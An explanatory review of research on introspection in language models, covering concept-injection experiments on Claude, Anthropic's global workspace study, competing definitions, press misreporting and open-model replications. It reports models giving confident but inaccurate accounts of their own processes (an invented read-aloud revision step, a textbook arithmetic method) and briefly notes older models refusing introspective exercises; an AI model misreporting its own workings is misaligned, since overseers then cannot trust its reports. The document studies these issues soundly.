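# Introspection in frontier and open language models: is the gap one of capability or of training?

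## What would it mean for a language model to introspect, and why might it fail to?

Introspection is the ability to observe one's own mental states and report on them, as people do when they say that they are hungry or have a tune in their head. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produces sentences about its own thoughts and intentions, and researchers have begun to test whether any of those sentences depend on what is happening inside the program. The best-known tests come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in the internal activity of several Claude models and found that the strongest could notice and name them in about a fifth of trials. Smaller models that anyone can download usually fail when a researcher simply asks them the same question.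 They may lack the ability, or their training may have taught them to deny inner states or never taught them to report any. Another possibility is that the test does not measure introspection in any model.

### Inside the model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The draw has a setting, the temperature, that controls how much chance enters into it. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

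$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature almost always yields the model's favourite, and a high one lets unlikely words through.

A language model turns text into probabilities through successive rounds of arithmetic called layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Olmo 3 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per position (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*). A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one position draw on those at earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the activations at the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). So if something unusual happens inside a model while it reads the third sentence of a prompt, a later answer can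 reflect it only if attention carries a trace of the event forward, or if the event changes a word that the model writes and then reads back. Someone reading the conversation can see that word but not the trace in the activations.

Training sets a model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its computing units, and these stay fixed while people use the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can run it, record every activation, and overwrite any of them during a computation. Outsiders can usually see only the text output of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on the Claude models and used four open-weight models instead.

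Researchers use this access in two main ways. They train probes, small classifiers that read some fact off the activations, such as which of nine sentences someone tampered with. And they perform concept injection. In Lindsey's recipe the researcher records the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for many other words. What remains is a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for bread. The researcher then adds this vector while the model works on something unrelated. Rubin and colleagues write the operation as

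$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r\, \hat v$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position, $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length one, $r$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 4$ the addition is four times as long as a typical activation. The text in front of the model does not change at all, so if the model reports something about bread, it did not read it there.

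### Base models and assistants

Developers build a model in two broad stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for a general audience. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete run. The 32B model was pre-trained on more than five trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each. It then went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or useful outputs. The team released the training data and checkpoints from every stage, whereas an ordinary open-weight release includes the final model and little information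 about how it was trained.

A base model has no settled character. If a researcher asks it whether it detects an unusual thought, it continues the text as a document might. Post-training largely produces the assistant that says "I" and its usual way of talking about itself.

Post-training could change what a model represents, or only how it uses those representations to answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Laubrock compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but the models' own answers did so poorly, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Several base models also did poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes could recover the truth from their activations, and in this case post-training fixed the answers. Neither task involved questions about the model itself,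 but the same kind of training changed how well answers reflected the information inside the models, which is a reason to take training seriously as a cause of failed self-report.

### Why asking is not enough

Asking a model about its own processes is not a reliable test of introspection, because a model that has learned to predict human text will produce human-like self-descriptions whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under "revision" it wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Human writers do read their drafts aloud and say so in print, so the model could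 have learned the claim from them. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, discusses this as the gaming problem, in which a system that has absorbed the way people talk about their minds can pass any test that checks only for that kind of talk.

A model's denials about itself deserve the same suspicion as its claims. When Comșa and Shanahan asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied, falsely, that it had none. A model that says it is just a program without inner states may be repeating what it learned in training, just as the model that wrote the elephant poem reproduced the habits of writers.

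### Definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan nonetheless think that some self-reports qualify. Under their lightweight definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes some state or mechanism inside the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. The elephant story doesn't qualify because nothing connects it to what the model computed. In their positive example, they told Gemini Pro 1.0 that it had a temperature setting and set it low. The model reviewed its recent answers, judged them consistent and unadventurous, and estimated that its temperature was relatively low. This report qualifies because the temperature affected the text on which the model based its estimate. At a high temperature, the same question produced a garbled and wrong answer.

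Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a self-report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report through the thermometer, but the person lacked privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without having to observe your own behaviour. Song and colleagues propose a testable definition of introspection as any process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that requires the same amount of computation or less and is available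 to a third party without special knowledge.

Models' reports of their own sampling temperature do not meet this standard for introspection. Song and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Google write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, which used sentences written at the low and high ends of the temperature range, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and both did no better than guessing.

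A model can also predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained two models on facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model then predicted its own answers to new questions better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, because the model reports how it would behave rather than a state it is in.

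Lindsey's own definition has four criteria. Accuracy requires the model's description of its state to be true, so a model that claims knowledge it does not have fails. Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to say so, the description is accurate but ungrounded. Internality rules out any influence that passes through the model's own written output. A model fails this criterion if it concludes from its own strange replies that a user has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its restrictions), because any reader of the transcript could conclude the same. The temperature estimate also fails this criterion.

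The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to identify. Lindsey requires the model to represent its state internally as a state, something like "a thought about love", before or during the report. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is true, the state caused it, and the influence was internal, but the model had registered nothing about its own state until the word came out. The Claude experiments give only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. In them, the model has to say whether it notices an unexpected thought, and a push toward the word "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes".

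Singh and colleagues think that this still falls short. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold. This rule would reliably detect interventions by a causal and internal route, but it would not monitor anything as its own state. They require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its ordinary representations, and accuracy alone can never show that it does. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal change can itself count as introspection, provided that the report is grounded and internal and does more than translate the change directly into an answer. Part of this dispute is about how to define introspection, which no experiment will settle.

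The accounts of Song, Lindsey and Singh share enough for a working definition. A model introspects when one of its internal states causes it to report that state accurately, by a route that an outside observer of the text does not have. This definition involves no claim about consciousness and leaves open the question of second-order computation. Zakharova would still not call this introspection. In her view, a language model has no lasting subject to which these states could belong, so it is only monitoring itself, as many systems do without introspecting.

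### Scoring the answers

In an injection test, the researcher runs some trials with an injected concept and some without, and asks the model each time whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Eight invented trials show how the scoring works.

| Trial | Injected concept | Model's answer | Detection | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bread | Yes, bread | hit | correct |
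| 2 | ocean | No | miss | none |
| 3 | justice | Yes, an apple | hit | wrong |
| 4 | dust | No | miss | none |
| 5 | nothing | No | correct rejection | – |
| 6 | nothing | Yes, an apple | false positive | – |
| 7 | nothing | No | correct rejection | – |
| 8 | nothing | No | correct rejection | – |

Detection means answering "yes" on a trial with an injection. The hit rate is the share of injection trials that get a "yes", here two of four, or 50%. Identification means naming the right concept, which happens in one of the four. The false positive rate is the share of empty trials that get a "yes", here 25%. Trial 6 casts doubt on trial 3, because it shows that this model sometimes reports an apple when nothing has been injected. A model that always answered "yes" would have a hit rate of 100%, even though its answers would not depend on whether anything had been injected. A model can also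 detect an injection without identifying the concept, and Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this happens in practice.

Signal detection theory, which Laubrock borrows from psychology, separates how well a judge tells two kinds of trial apart from how willing the judge is to say "yes". The usual measure of the former is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

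where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the table, $d' = 0 - (-0.67) = 0.67$. Now suppose that further training makes the same model very reluctant to say "yes", and its false positive rate drops to 1%. If $d'$ stays where it was, the hit rate drops from 50% to about 5%. Over twenty injections that is one success, and most observers would call the model incapable, although it separates the two kinds of trial exactly as well as before.

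### Four explanations

Suppose a small open model answers "no" on nearly every trial. The capability explanation is that weaker models do not compute the information about their own states that a correct answer needs. A successful probe alone does not refute this explanation, because a probe can find information even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues altered Olmo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pre-training, a probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time while the model's answers stayed at chance, 11.1%. But the probe also scored 37.2%, well above chance, on the network before any training, when its weights were still random. The capability explanation would be false if a failing model turned out to hold the information in a form that its own later layers can already use, for instance if rewording the question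 were enough to produce correct answers.

According to the trained-denial explanation, the model has usable information about its inner states, but post-training taught it to deny having them. Gemini's denial of its temperature is at least the kind of statement this explanation predicts. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better. The explanation is false if removing the denial only makes a model say "yes" more often both with and without an injection. It requires that the model could already distinguish the two cases, which in signal detection terms means that its underlying $d'$ was above zero before the denial was removed.

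The missing-training explanation also assumes that the model has information about its own states, but attributes the failure to training, which never taught the model to use that information in its answers. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives reasons one might expect this. In pre-training, a model predicts text that others wrote, so it helps to represent people well but hardly helps to represent its own activations. Training on human preferences rewards learning what users like. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics comes closest to rewarding introspection, because the model works with its own text, but it can usually judge its reasoning by rereading it. The essay also notes that "I" refers to somebody else in nearly all the text a model is trained on, so describing its own activations would not help it predict the next message in an online discussion. Even a model with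 access to its states might therefore never mention them.

This explanation would be false if models reported their states without any training aimed at it, or if such training failed to carry over to concepts it had not included. Rubin's base model already provides some evidence against it. By the end of base training, before any post-training, the model identified the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials at its best injection settings, but in only 37.7% at a deeper layer. The task was also more modest than naming a thought, since the model only had to identify which sentence had been altered.

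Both training explanations also have to account for the frontier models. Frontier developers use the same broad training stages, so if those stages teach denial, or teach nothing about self-report, the strongest Claude models should fail too. Their post-training may have differed in some way that mattered, or their greater capability may have made the difference, which would lend considerable support to the capability explanation. Lindsey leaves open whether the gaps between the Claude models come from pre-training, post-training or both. Different small models may also fail for different reasons.

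The fourth possibility is that no model introspects and the strong ones only appear to. Singh and colleagues observe that when a test contains only injected and ordinary trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has altered its activations, so a correct "yes" could be a response to the alteration or just to the unusual state. A model that reacts to any unusual state would score perfectly on detection, and the gap between large and small models would then be a gap in something other than introspection. This claim is false if some model can reliably distinguish a concept that a researcher injected from an equally unusual one that the prompt suggested, and can name the injected concept before its own output reveals it.

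## What has been claimed about introspection in frontier models, and on what evidence?

Most claims that frontier models can introspect trace back to Lindsey's injection experiment. Lindsey concludes only that current models have "some functional introspective awareness" and that it is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study.

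### Making and adding a concept vector

To build the vector for a word, Lindsey took the activations for "Tell me about {word}" at the colon after "Assistant", the last position before the reply begins, when the model is about to talk about the word. The average that he subtracted came from 100 baseline words, a miscellany that runs from gondolas and bacon to patience:

$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h(b)$$

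Here $h(w)$ is the activation at a given layer after the request about word $w$, and the sum runs over the baseline words. The subtraction removes what the requests have in common, such as a user wanting information, and leaves what is specific to the word. The main experiment used 50 words, including dust, trumpets, origami, secrecy and algorithms.

Lindsey then multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the layer it came from, at every position from the line break before the question to the end of the model's answer. The vector therefore pushes the model towards the word throughout the reply, so the word may well appear even if the model hasn't noticed anything.

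In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that they will inject one about a specific word on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey ran 50 trials at temperature 1 for each combination of model, layer and strength, and kept the first 100 tokens of each reply.

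Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to answer yes, name the injected concept or something close to it, report the detection before mentioning the concept, and be coherent. The detection had to come first because a model that had already written "bread" could have inferred the injection from its own output rather than detecting it internally.

The instructions to the judge are somewhat looser than this. They allow an answer that mentions noticing the thought "prior to, or along with" the word, and one of their examples of an acceptable answer has the model say it feels drawn to the idea of the word. A model strongly pushed towards "bread" might produce that sentence without registering the push as unusual. The interpretation therefore depends on how many of the successes were of this weaker kind, though most of the published examples begin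 with a clear statement that the model has noticed something.

### The results for Opus 4.1

| Test on Opus 4.1 | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector at the best layer and strength | 50 | about 20% detected and named |
| No injection | 100 | 0 reports of an injected thought |
| Concept vector, with an invitation to discuss any concept if the answer is no | 50 | 18% detected |
| Random vector, much stronger | 100 | 9 detected |
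| Concept vector, no mention of injection in the prompt | 50 | 2 replies suggestive of introspection |

Twenty per cent of 50 trials is about ten successes, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 11% to 33%. It is also the best result from a search over many layers and strengths, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. The slightly reworded prompt in the third row gave 18%, so the result is probably not a fluke of one setting.

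With no false positives in 100 control trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but this is far below the success rate. A success is also harder to produce by chance than a false positive, because the model must name the right word as well as say "yes", and it has almost no chance of guessing "origami". So the answers of Opus 4.1 do depend on what Lindsey injected, at least some of the time.

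The model did best when the injection came about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at strength 2 or 4. When the injection came later than that, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting that it had detected anything. Because Lindsey took each vector from the layer where he injected it, the best layer could be where the model represents concepts most clearly, where it can best detect a disturbance, or both.

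One explanation is that the vectors simply make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this with 20 unrelated questions to which the right answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether the model has a physical form. The same vectors at strength 2 did not produce more yeses. Another possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey tried the version in the third row, which let the model talk about any concept after answering no. The success rate hardly changed. These two controls do not address other objections.

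Lindsey tested 50 words from each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success in all five and did best with abstract nouns such as justice, betrayal and tradition. Lindsey suggests that the model may be able to detect unusual activity only along certain directions. A simpler explanation could be that abstract words have longer vectors, since the vectors are multiplied by the strength without first being scaled to the same length.

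The model detected no random vectors, which stand for no concept, until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. At strength 4, it detected concept vectors with their sign reversed about as often as ordinary ones. In both cases the model reported words with no evident pattern, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words, although it may really have detected that something was there.

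The last row of the table shows the clearest limit on the finding. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining that a thought might be injected. It answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. This is a signal-detection $d'$ of about 0.64, so the injection did affect the answers. But only two of the 50 replies under injection, one about amphitheatres and one about memories, suggested introspection, so the finding depends on telling the model what to look for.

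### How the model fails

Even at the best settings, models fail about four trials in five. At low strengths, the most common failure is a plain "no", perhaps because the disturbance is too small to notice. But the model misses some concepts at strengths where it detects others.

In some trials the model denies detecting an injected thought, then mentions the injected concept. With the vector for "ocean", it wrote that it detected no injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey allows that the model might have detected the injection while something else, such as an impulse to refuse, kept it from saying so, which would fit the trained-denial explanation. It is equally possible that the vector made the model write about the ocean without the model detecting anything, and we can't tell which happened from the transcript alone.

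High vector strengths cause what Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "dust", the model claimed to perceive a faint speck of dust, and with "vegetables", it claimed that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text often became garbled. The test therefore works only when the vector is strong enough for the model to detect but weak enough that it can still answer.

Injections in later layers produced another kind of near miss. When "amphitheaters" was injected, the model first denied any injected thought, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then reported that the word had appeared in an unusual way. The judge does not count such replies, because by then the model could have noticed the odd word by reading its own answer.

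Successful replies contain much that the experiment can't confirm. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing, as if someone had switched the concept on. The injection confirms only that the model noticed something and that it concerned constellations. The rest may be confabulation, a plausible account with no basis in what happened.

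### Thoughts, intentions and control

Lindsey ran three other experiments on the same models, each testing something other than noticing an injected thought. The first tests whether a model confuses an injected concept with the text in front of it. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and injected an unrelated concept at that sentence's token positions. In one condition he asked the model which word it thought about while reading, and in the other he asked it to repeat the sentence. The judge matched the word to a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The repetition had to be exact.

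All the models could do both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injection does not simply make a model hallucinate a different input. But the model never has to decide whether anything has happened to it. A model that is asked for a word while a vector pushes it towards "bread" is close to Lindsey's example of a model that says "love" only because a vector pushes it to. He regards the result as unsurprising, and reports that the Opus models did much worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately.

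The second experiment concerns intentions. Some models let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it.

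In two controls, injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right word after the prefill. The model's judgment about whether it chose the word therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, which a reader of the conversation cannot see. In a sense, Lindsey demonstrated access to an internal state by leading the model to claim a word that a researcher had chosen. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detection had no effect, which suggests that models use separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

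In the third experiment, the model copied out a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about something else, such as aquariums. Lindsey measured how closely the model's activations matched the vector for that word. They matched it more closely when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but even in the second case the match was usually closer than for an unrelated word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked much like an instruction. Every model showed the effect. In Opus 4.1 the concept had faded by the final layer, so the model represented aquariums without any tendency to write about them. Lindsey says this control of an internal state may not require introspection as he defines it.

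### The global workspace paper

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can report. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read.

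To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For an activation in a middle layer, it estimates which words that activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They made a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, calculated the effect on the final layer at that position and every later one, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

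$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's ordinary last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers then read the highest-scoring tokens. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the last step directly to the activation, which works less well in early layers. Averaging over many prompts picks up what the model could put into words on some occasion, not only what it is about to say in the current one.

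Every token has its own direction at each layer. Combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, form what the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

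They also took concept vectors made by Lindsey's method and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. At equal size, swapping the inside part succeeded in 59% of trials, against 5% for the outside part. When the researchers also stopped the outside part from bringing the concept back into the J-space in later layers, the outside part's effect disappeared.

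Some of this is expected, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's words. Altering those directions should therefore change its words more than altering others would. The stronger evidence is that the same directions also affect the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the J-space, though not in the text, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. A single swap of France for China also changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency.

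Other information guides the model without being reportable in this way. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed the information Claude used to answer questions about the language, but Claude still had the correct information and used it to continue the text.

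A user's request can also change what a model can report. When researchers asked Claude to continue a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked when the events took place, the word appeared while Claude was reading the same text.

This makes it harder to choose between the explanations for why smaller models fail. A model may hold information, and even use it, in a form it can't report. A successful probe on an open model could be finding information of this kind, which the model would fail to report even if no training had taught it to deny inner states.

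The study also made an important change to Lindsey's injection test. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought, then prefilled its reply with a claim to have detected one. With no concept injected, the most likely word to complete the claim was "elephant", which also ranked high in the J-lens while the model was reading the question. When the researchers injected another concept during the question, such as lightning, the model named it in most trials. It did not produce the word earlier in the reply, so the injection had made the concept available to report rather than forcing it into the text at once.

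Comparing this majority with the 20% for Opus 4.1 does not show that Claude improved. From the description, the prefilled claim seems to have remained in place during the injections. If so, the model had no opportunity to say no, and the test measures whether it can name a concept, not whether it notices one. Anthropic's summary does not mention the prefill and says only that the researchers asked Claude to report what, if anything, it noticed.

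### What the press kept and what it changed

Journalists reported the caveats. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* for IBM, and VentureBeat's article all give the one-in-five rate and warn that models confabulate. VentureBeat also quotes Lindsey's advice to users: "Right now, you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning."

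Lindsey told the model about injected thoughts and asked whether it detected one, but several articles misreport the question. VentureBeat opens with researchers injecting "betrayal" and asking Claude whether it noticed anything unusual, and Brodsky describes the experiment the same way. That question came from a separate test, in which only two of 50 replies suggested introspection. A reader of either article would think that Claude spontaneously notices injected thoughts about a fifth of the time.

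An Ars Technica article by Kyle Orland, *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes*, mentions the separate test but describes the result as an improvement to a "42 percent success rate". That figure was the share of trials in which the model answered yes, and it also answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection. By Lindsey's standard the success rate was 4%, so the article reports an improvement on a test where Opus 4.1 did much worse than in the main experiment. Orland does include the 20% success rate from the main experiment and the warning about confabulation. The blog ArnoldIT then summarised the article under the headline *LLMs Fail at Introspection* (2025), which leaves out even the occasional success.

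The same problem arises with Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026). Its headline includes both the one-in-five rate and the absence of false positives in a hundred trials, while many full articles don't report both. But the headline also claims there was "nothing in the prompt to hint at it". The prompt told the model that a researcher would inject a thought on half the trials, though it didn't hint at the word "bread".

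Other accounts give a general impression instead of a number. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) introduces Lindsey's result by saying that models could "at least sometimes" detect and describe the injections, and that this "looked a lot like introspection". That is accurate, but the introduction doesn't say how often the models succeeded. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports a "limited ability" but adds that Claude Opus can describe how it reasons.

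Lindsey's experiments do not support that added claim, because they tested whether a model could report a single planted concept, not a chain of reasoning. Earlier work at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Scientific American reports that researchers found Claude does simple sums by a process unlike the one children learn at school, but when they asked it how it had solved an equation, it fluently described the textbook method instead.

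Some coverage also got details wrong. Brodsky gives "dust" as an example of an imagined sensation that researchers had not mentioned, but dust was one of the 50 injected concepts. The model claimed to perceive a speck of it because the injected vector was too strong. Coverage also differs on whether introspection improves with general capability. VentureBeat reports a "clear trend", whereas Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line".

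### Quotations from the models

After Lindsey injected "betrayal", Opus 4.1 wrote that it was experiencing something that felt like an intrusive thought, sudden and disconnected from the conversation. This was the most widely repeated line. Transformer put the phrase in its headline, and VentureBeat opened with it, adding that the system "paused before responding".

This example was separate from the trials behind the 20%. Lindsey made the vector from two contrasting scenarios, which Transformer describes as one person keeping a friend's secret and another giving it away. He chose the scenarios and strengths for these illustrations by hand, and calls them cherry-picked in that sense. A reader of Transformer complained that an earlier subtitle made the quotation sound sinister when researchers had selected the concept. The reader argued that Claude would have said something pleasant if they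 had injected something pleasant. Transformer changed the subtitle.

The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the words around "betrayal". The experiment is evidence that the model detected something and identified the concept, but not that the thought felt sudden, or felt like anything.

Remarks that a chatbot makes in ordinary conversation are even weaker evidence of introspection. VentureBeat quotes a response from Claude about whether it is conscious: "I find myself genuinely uncertain about this." The response also includes the claim that something happens when Claude engages with ideas that feels meaningful to it. Nobody had altered a known state in the model and checked whether the answer changed, so there is nothing to compare the statement with.

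The workspace study provides a little evidence about such language. The researchers asked Claude to describe what it was like to be itself at that moment, and suppressed the J-space while it answered. The reply stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when Claude described what somebody else was experiencing in an imaginary scene. The J-space therefore contributes to fiction about other people's experience as well as to Claude's descriptions of its own, and vivid language about an inner life is no sign that a model is observing one.

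Many readers nonetheless took the July study as an announcement that Claude is conscious. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, notes that both admirers and critics made this mistake. Anthropic had written that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, though it did make a claim about access consciousness, which means only that a system can report information, reason with it and use it to guide its actions. The mistake is partly understandable, because much of the study's vocabulary comes from research on human consciousness.

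Lindsey seems to have been ambivalent about the results. He told VentureBeat that he could hardly believe a language model could produce them, but also that for each one he knew "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would produce it. VentureBeat goes further than his interview or his experiments when it concludes that models already have genuine introspective awareness in rudimentary form, and that only its growth and reliability remain in question.

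### Why outsiders cannot repeat the test

Outsiders can't read or alter the activations of a closed model, and they can't use a prompt as a substitute for an injection, because the model would read the prompt. The J-lens also requires access to the activations, since calculating $J_\ell$ means following small changes through all the layers.

Lindsey published the prompt, the word lists and the instructions to the judge, so others can repeat the procedure on open models, as Lederman and Mahowald did for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Outsiders can't check the figures for Claude. If an open model scores lower than Opus 4.1, the two will also differ in size, training data and post-training, and outsiders can't vary any of these in Claude to isolate the cause. Injection strengths are also hard to compare. Lindsey multiplied the concept vector itself, while Rubin and colleagues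 scaled theirs to the typical length of an activation, so a strength of 2 or 4 is a different amount in each study.

Outsiders can only question closed models and compare the answers with facts they can establish another way. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, did this with the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Without the system prompt that a chat service normally supplies, the models could identify their model family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on a capability index. Access to the web and self-testing tools barely changed their estimates.

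Variengien suggests that models describe themselves mainly on the basis of what people wrote about earlier models. This is a useful warning about self-description, but a model's version number is not an internal state in the sense relevant to introspection. A model could get its own name wrong and still detect an injected thought, or the reverse.

Anthropic has allowed some outside scrutiny of the workspace study. It released code and a demonstration on open-weight models, and published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. His reproduction is evidence that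 the workspace is not unique to Claude, but it does not check the injection results on Claude itself.

Anthropic has also released several generations of models since Opus 4.1, and the one-in-five figure does not apply to them. The published variant on Sonnet 4.5 reports neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of injection studies and repeats existing tests on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that factors other than introspection can account for much of what open models do. The most likely candidates for real introspection are the models whose internals only their developers can access, and Shiller thinks researchers with that access now need to show that those models are different.

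## What happens when the same test is run on open models?

The largest open models often notice an injection but frequently get the concept wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found this when they ran Anthropic's test on two of them in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, also released as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Results for smaller models vary more. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, matched Anthropic's 20% success rate with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only at its best settings. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gave a different test to eight models of up to 15 billion parameters and concluded that none could tell whether its computation had changed.

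| Model | Study | Trials with an alteration | "Yes" with an alteration | "Yes" without one | Correct concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 61,575 | 30–60% for strong injections | 0% | 10.5% at one late layer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 26,272 | at least 25% at the best layer | 0% | 4.5% at one middle layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hahami and colleagues | about 10 per setting | – | – | 20% at the best setting |
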